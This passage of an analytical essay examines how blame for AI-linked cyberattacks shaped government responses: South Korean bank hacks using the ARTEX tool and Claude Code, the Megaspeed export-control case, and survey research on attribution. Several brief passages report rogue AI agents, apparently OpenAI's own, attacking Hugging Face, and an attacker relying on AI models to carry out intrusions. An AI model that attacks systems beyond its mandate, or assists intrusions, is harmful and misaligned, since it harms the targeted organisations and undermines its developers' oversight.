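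ARTEX was poor evidence of who was behind an attack. Later in October, Vapor Panda, a more sophisticated group linked to China, used it against more than 200 organizations in a separate campaign. CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers said he had often seen different groups using ARTEX (Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools*). Logpresso, a Korean company, later connected a Telegram account from the résumé session to a Chinese group that floods websites with traffic for paying clients, but warned that the link did not prove who had carried out the hacks (The Straits Times' *AI-powered attacks on South Korean financial sectors linked to Chinese DDoS group*).

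It is also hard to say which company's model was used in the attacks. The Business Times' *China-based suspect in South Korea bank hacks used AI, Claude tools* (2026) lists Claude among the models. The more detailed accounts say that ARTEX ran mainly on DeepSeek and that models from Zhipu and xAI were used inside Claude Code. Claude Code can run other companies' models, so when the attacker asked "Claude" about selling stolen data, another company's model may have answered.

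Whichever model the attacker used, AI seems to have mattered a great deal. Meyers did not consider the attacker highly skilled and doubted that one person could have attacked on this scale without AI, according to the Korean-language report *20대 중국계 해커” 분석에 中 “해킹 반대” 원론 입장* (Yoon, 2026).

The government had chosen its response before CrowdStrike named a suspect. On October 4 the chairman of the Financial Services Commission, the financial regulator, called for "AI attacks defended by AI" (The Straits Times' *South Korean president orders probe into data leaks across financial industry*). Two days later President Lee Jae Myung told his cabinet to speed up the development of AI security tools (The Korea Times' *Lee orders dedication of personnel, resources to handling hacking attacks* (2026)). Regulators also considered relaxing rules that keep banks' internal networks separate from the internet,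 because the rules make it hard to use AI for defense. South Korea adopted the rules after hackers hit its banks and broadcasters in 2013.

These measures would accelerate one kind of AI work, and none punished China or restricted a developer. The main restriction on the technology came from ARTEX's author, who stopped releasing it publicly.

In a domestic case that same autumn, police caught seven suspects who had allegedly used generative AI in hacking about 90 Korean organizations and stealing 8.2 million records, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Seven arrested for using generative AI to hack 90 organizations*. The thefts were much larger than the bank leaks by that count, but police had suspects they could arrest and handled the thefts as an extortion case.

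### Nvidia and Megaspeed

The Megaspeed scandal is the clearest recent case of a foreign accusation leading to export controls, though it was about spying and chips, not an attack by an AI system.

On October 29, 2026, The New York Times reported that American intelligence officials believed Alice Huang, who used to run the Singapore data center company Megaspeed, was working for Chinese intelligence. She had a close relationship with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who is not related to her. He acknowledged an affair and resigned on November 12. The board reinstated him by November 23, after Trump pressed its members, as Lau and colleagues recount.

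Megaspeed had bought about $4.6 billion of Nvidia equipment and rented much of it to Alibaba, according to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*. On November 16 the Commerce Department issued its rule against Chinese developers renting restricted chips abroad. A week later it put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on the Entity List, a trade blacklist. Companies on the list need licenses to buy American technology, and their applications are usually refused. In Congress, members of both parties tried to add chip restrictions to the annual defense bill. One proposal would permanently ban selling China the most advanced chips or giving it remote access to them.

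The public evidence is incomplete. The spying claim comes from US officials speaking to newspapers, and China denies it. The Justice Department is criminally investigating Megaspeed but has not charged it, and the company denies wrongdoing. Alibaba called the listing of its unit "erroneous".

Megaspeed's blacklisting is a good example of a crisis reviving a stalled measure. Engadget's *Commerce Department adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist* reports that the government had been investigating the company since 2024 and that Nvidia had put it on an internal "no sell" list in June 2025. Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* covered the smuggling allegations when they became public in October 2025. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that his department had wanted the listing for months. Commerce acted within four weeks of the spy story. The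 scandal is a less convincing trigger for the rule on renting chips, because the House had already voted in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access.

### Whether the culprit decided the response

| Case | Who got the blame | Main government response |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | A Chinese state-sponsored group, and to some extent AI | Congressional scrutiny |
| South Korean banks | An unidentified Chinese speaker | Police investigation, faster work on defensive AI |
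| Megaspeed | Chinese intelligence, a chip buyer and Nvidia's chief executive | Blacklisting, limits on renting chips |
| Hugging Face and other rogue agent incidents | AI companies and their agents | Bills for shutdown powers and release approval, a voluntary accord |

Blame on the technology did lead to proposals for licensing and shutdowns, but Congress had passed none of them by early December. The companies ordered the main training halts themselves. The link between foreign blame and racing is much weaker, because Trump was promising to win the race before any of these accusations and none of the responses in the table aimed to build AGI faster.

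The severity of the incidents doesn't explain the differences in response. GTG-1002 got into high-value targets and led to little more than questions from Congress, while the Megaspeed case, which involved no hacking, led to the toughest measures. But none of the incidents killed anyone, and deaths might matter more than any other factor.

Existing legal powers explain the government's response better than blame does, as they did after earlier cyberattacks. The Commerce Department can blacklist a Singapore company in a day, but no American official has a comparable power to license a model. When officials wanted Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market in June, they used export controls, even though Anthropic is an American company and the concern was a weakness in its own product. Officials can therefore use export controls whether they blame a foreign rival or the technology.

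In June 2026 the administration decided not to blacklist DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies, partly to avoid raising tensions with Beijing, according to Outlook India's *US Blacklists Singapore-Based Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Espionage Probe And Alice Huang Ties*. The administration blacklisted Megaspeed four days after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Blacklisting companies based in Southeast Asia probably offended Beijing less than blacklisting DeepSeek would have.

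Lobbying may help explain the long delay before that. The New York Times reported that Commerce agents investigated Megaspeed until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, after which the Justice Department took over the case. Commerce says it followed proper procedure.

Party politics affected whom people blamed. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes how Senator Elizabeth Warren, whose party had just won Congress, used the Chinese espionage scandal to argue that technology executives cannot police themselves and need federal regulation. The split was not strictly partisan, since Republican Speaker Mike Johnson supported adding chip restrictions to the defense bill.

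### What survey experiments have found

Most experiments on blame and cyberattacks predate rogue agents. In these experiments, researchers describe an imaginary attack, randomly vary one detail, and ask people what the government should do.

In 2017 Sarah Kreps and Debak Das found that Americans were much more willing to support airstrikes after a cyberattack that killed people than after one that cost money. Attribution that both parties accepted had a smaller effect, but it increased support for a wider range of responses. In a 2023 study, Kathryn Hedgecock and Lauren Sukin found instead that the scale of an attack made little difference, and that the certainty and timing of attribution mattered most.

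In an experiment with about 2,000 Americans, published in 2024 by Eric Jardine, Nathaniel Porter and Ryan Shandler, support for retaliation fell as attribution became less certain. Participants gave rivals less benefit of the doubt than allies, and they relied more on their existing views of the suspected country when the evidence was unclear. A president who blamed China on moderate evidence might therefore meet less resistance than one who blamed a friendly government.

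Attacks can also raise support for regulation. In 2021 Keren Snider and colleagues showed 1,022 Israelis simulated television reports of cyberattacks. Viewers became more supportive of strict cybersecurity rules, largely because they felt more threatened.

No published experiment seems to have tested whether people would want different policies if the same attack came from a rival rather than from an American company's agents. There is even less evidence about officials, and most of it comes from exercises like RAND's. People may also react differently to a real attack than to one described in a survey.

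### Mistakes, false flags and convenient culprits

Early suspicions can last long enough to influence policy, as the suspicion of foreign involvement in the anthrax letters did. Attackers can also create such suspicions deliberately. In February 2018, hackers disrupted the computers of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, with malware that contained forged traces of a North Korean group. The United States later charged Russian military officers with the attack. AI makes this kind of deception easier. When the Korean banks were attacked, anyone could download ARTEX, and an impostor who knew no Chinese could have asked a model to write the prompts in Chinese.

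Developers' logs are harder to forge than files on an attacker's server because they can include records of payments and connections. Much of that advantage disappears when an attacker buys access through a reseller, as the Korean attacker probably did with DeepSeek.

Some leaders name a suspect without waiting for evidence. South Korea's main opposition party asked for an investigation of North Korea within days of the first bank breach. In December 2020, a day after his own secretary of state had blamed Russia for the SolarWinds hack, Trump suggested that it might have been China. Denials don't reliably show who was responsible either. In August 2026, when the US Justice Department seized websites that it tied to Chinese state hackers, Beijing objected to disinformation spread "for political purposes", according to Global Times' *US statement lacks factual evidence and turns facts on their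 head* (2026). Beijing used almost the same phrase about the Korean bank breaches, although CrowdStrike had not accused the Chinese state in that case.

Companies also have an interest in where blame falls. Blaming a state-sponsored attacker for Claude's misuse is less embarrassing for Anthropic than blaming weak safeguards, and it supports the company's case for keeping chips out of China. CrowdStrike sells protection against the kind of attackers it describes. These interests don't make the companies' findings wrong, but a government should have its own people examine the evidence before it retaliates.

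The most dangerous mistake would be to blame a foreign state for a rogue agent's attack. OpenAI took nine days from the start of the Hugging Face attack to work out that its own agents were probably responsible. If the agents had shut down a power grid instead, officials might have spent those days planning a response to China. Ortega's 24-hour deadline would not have helped much, because it starts only when the developer discovers the incident.
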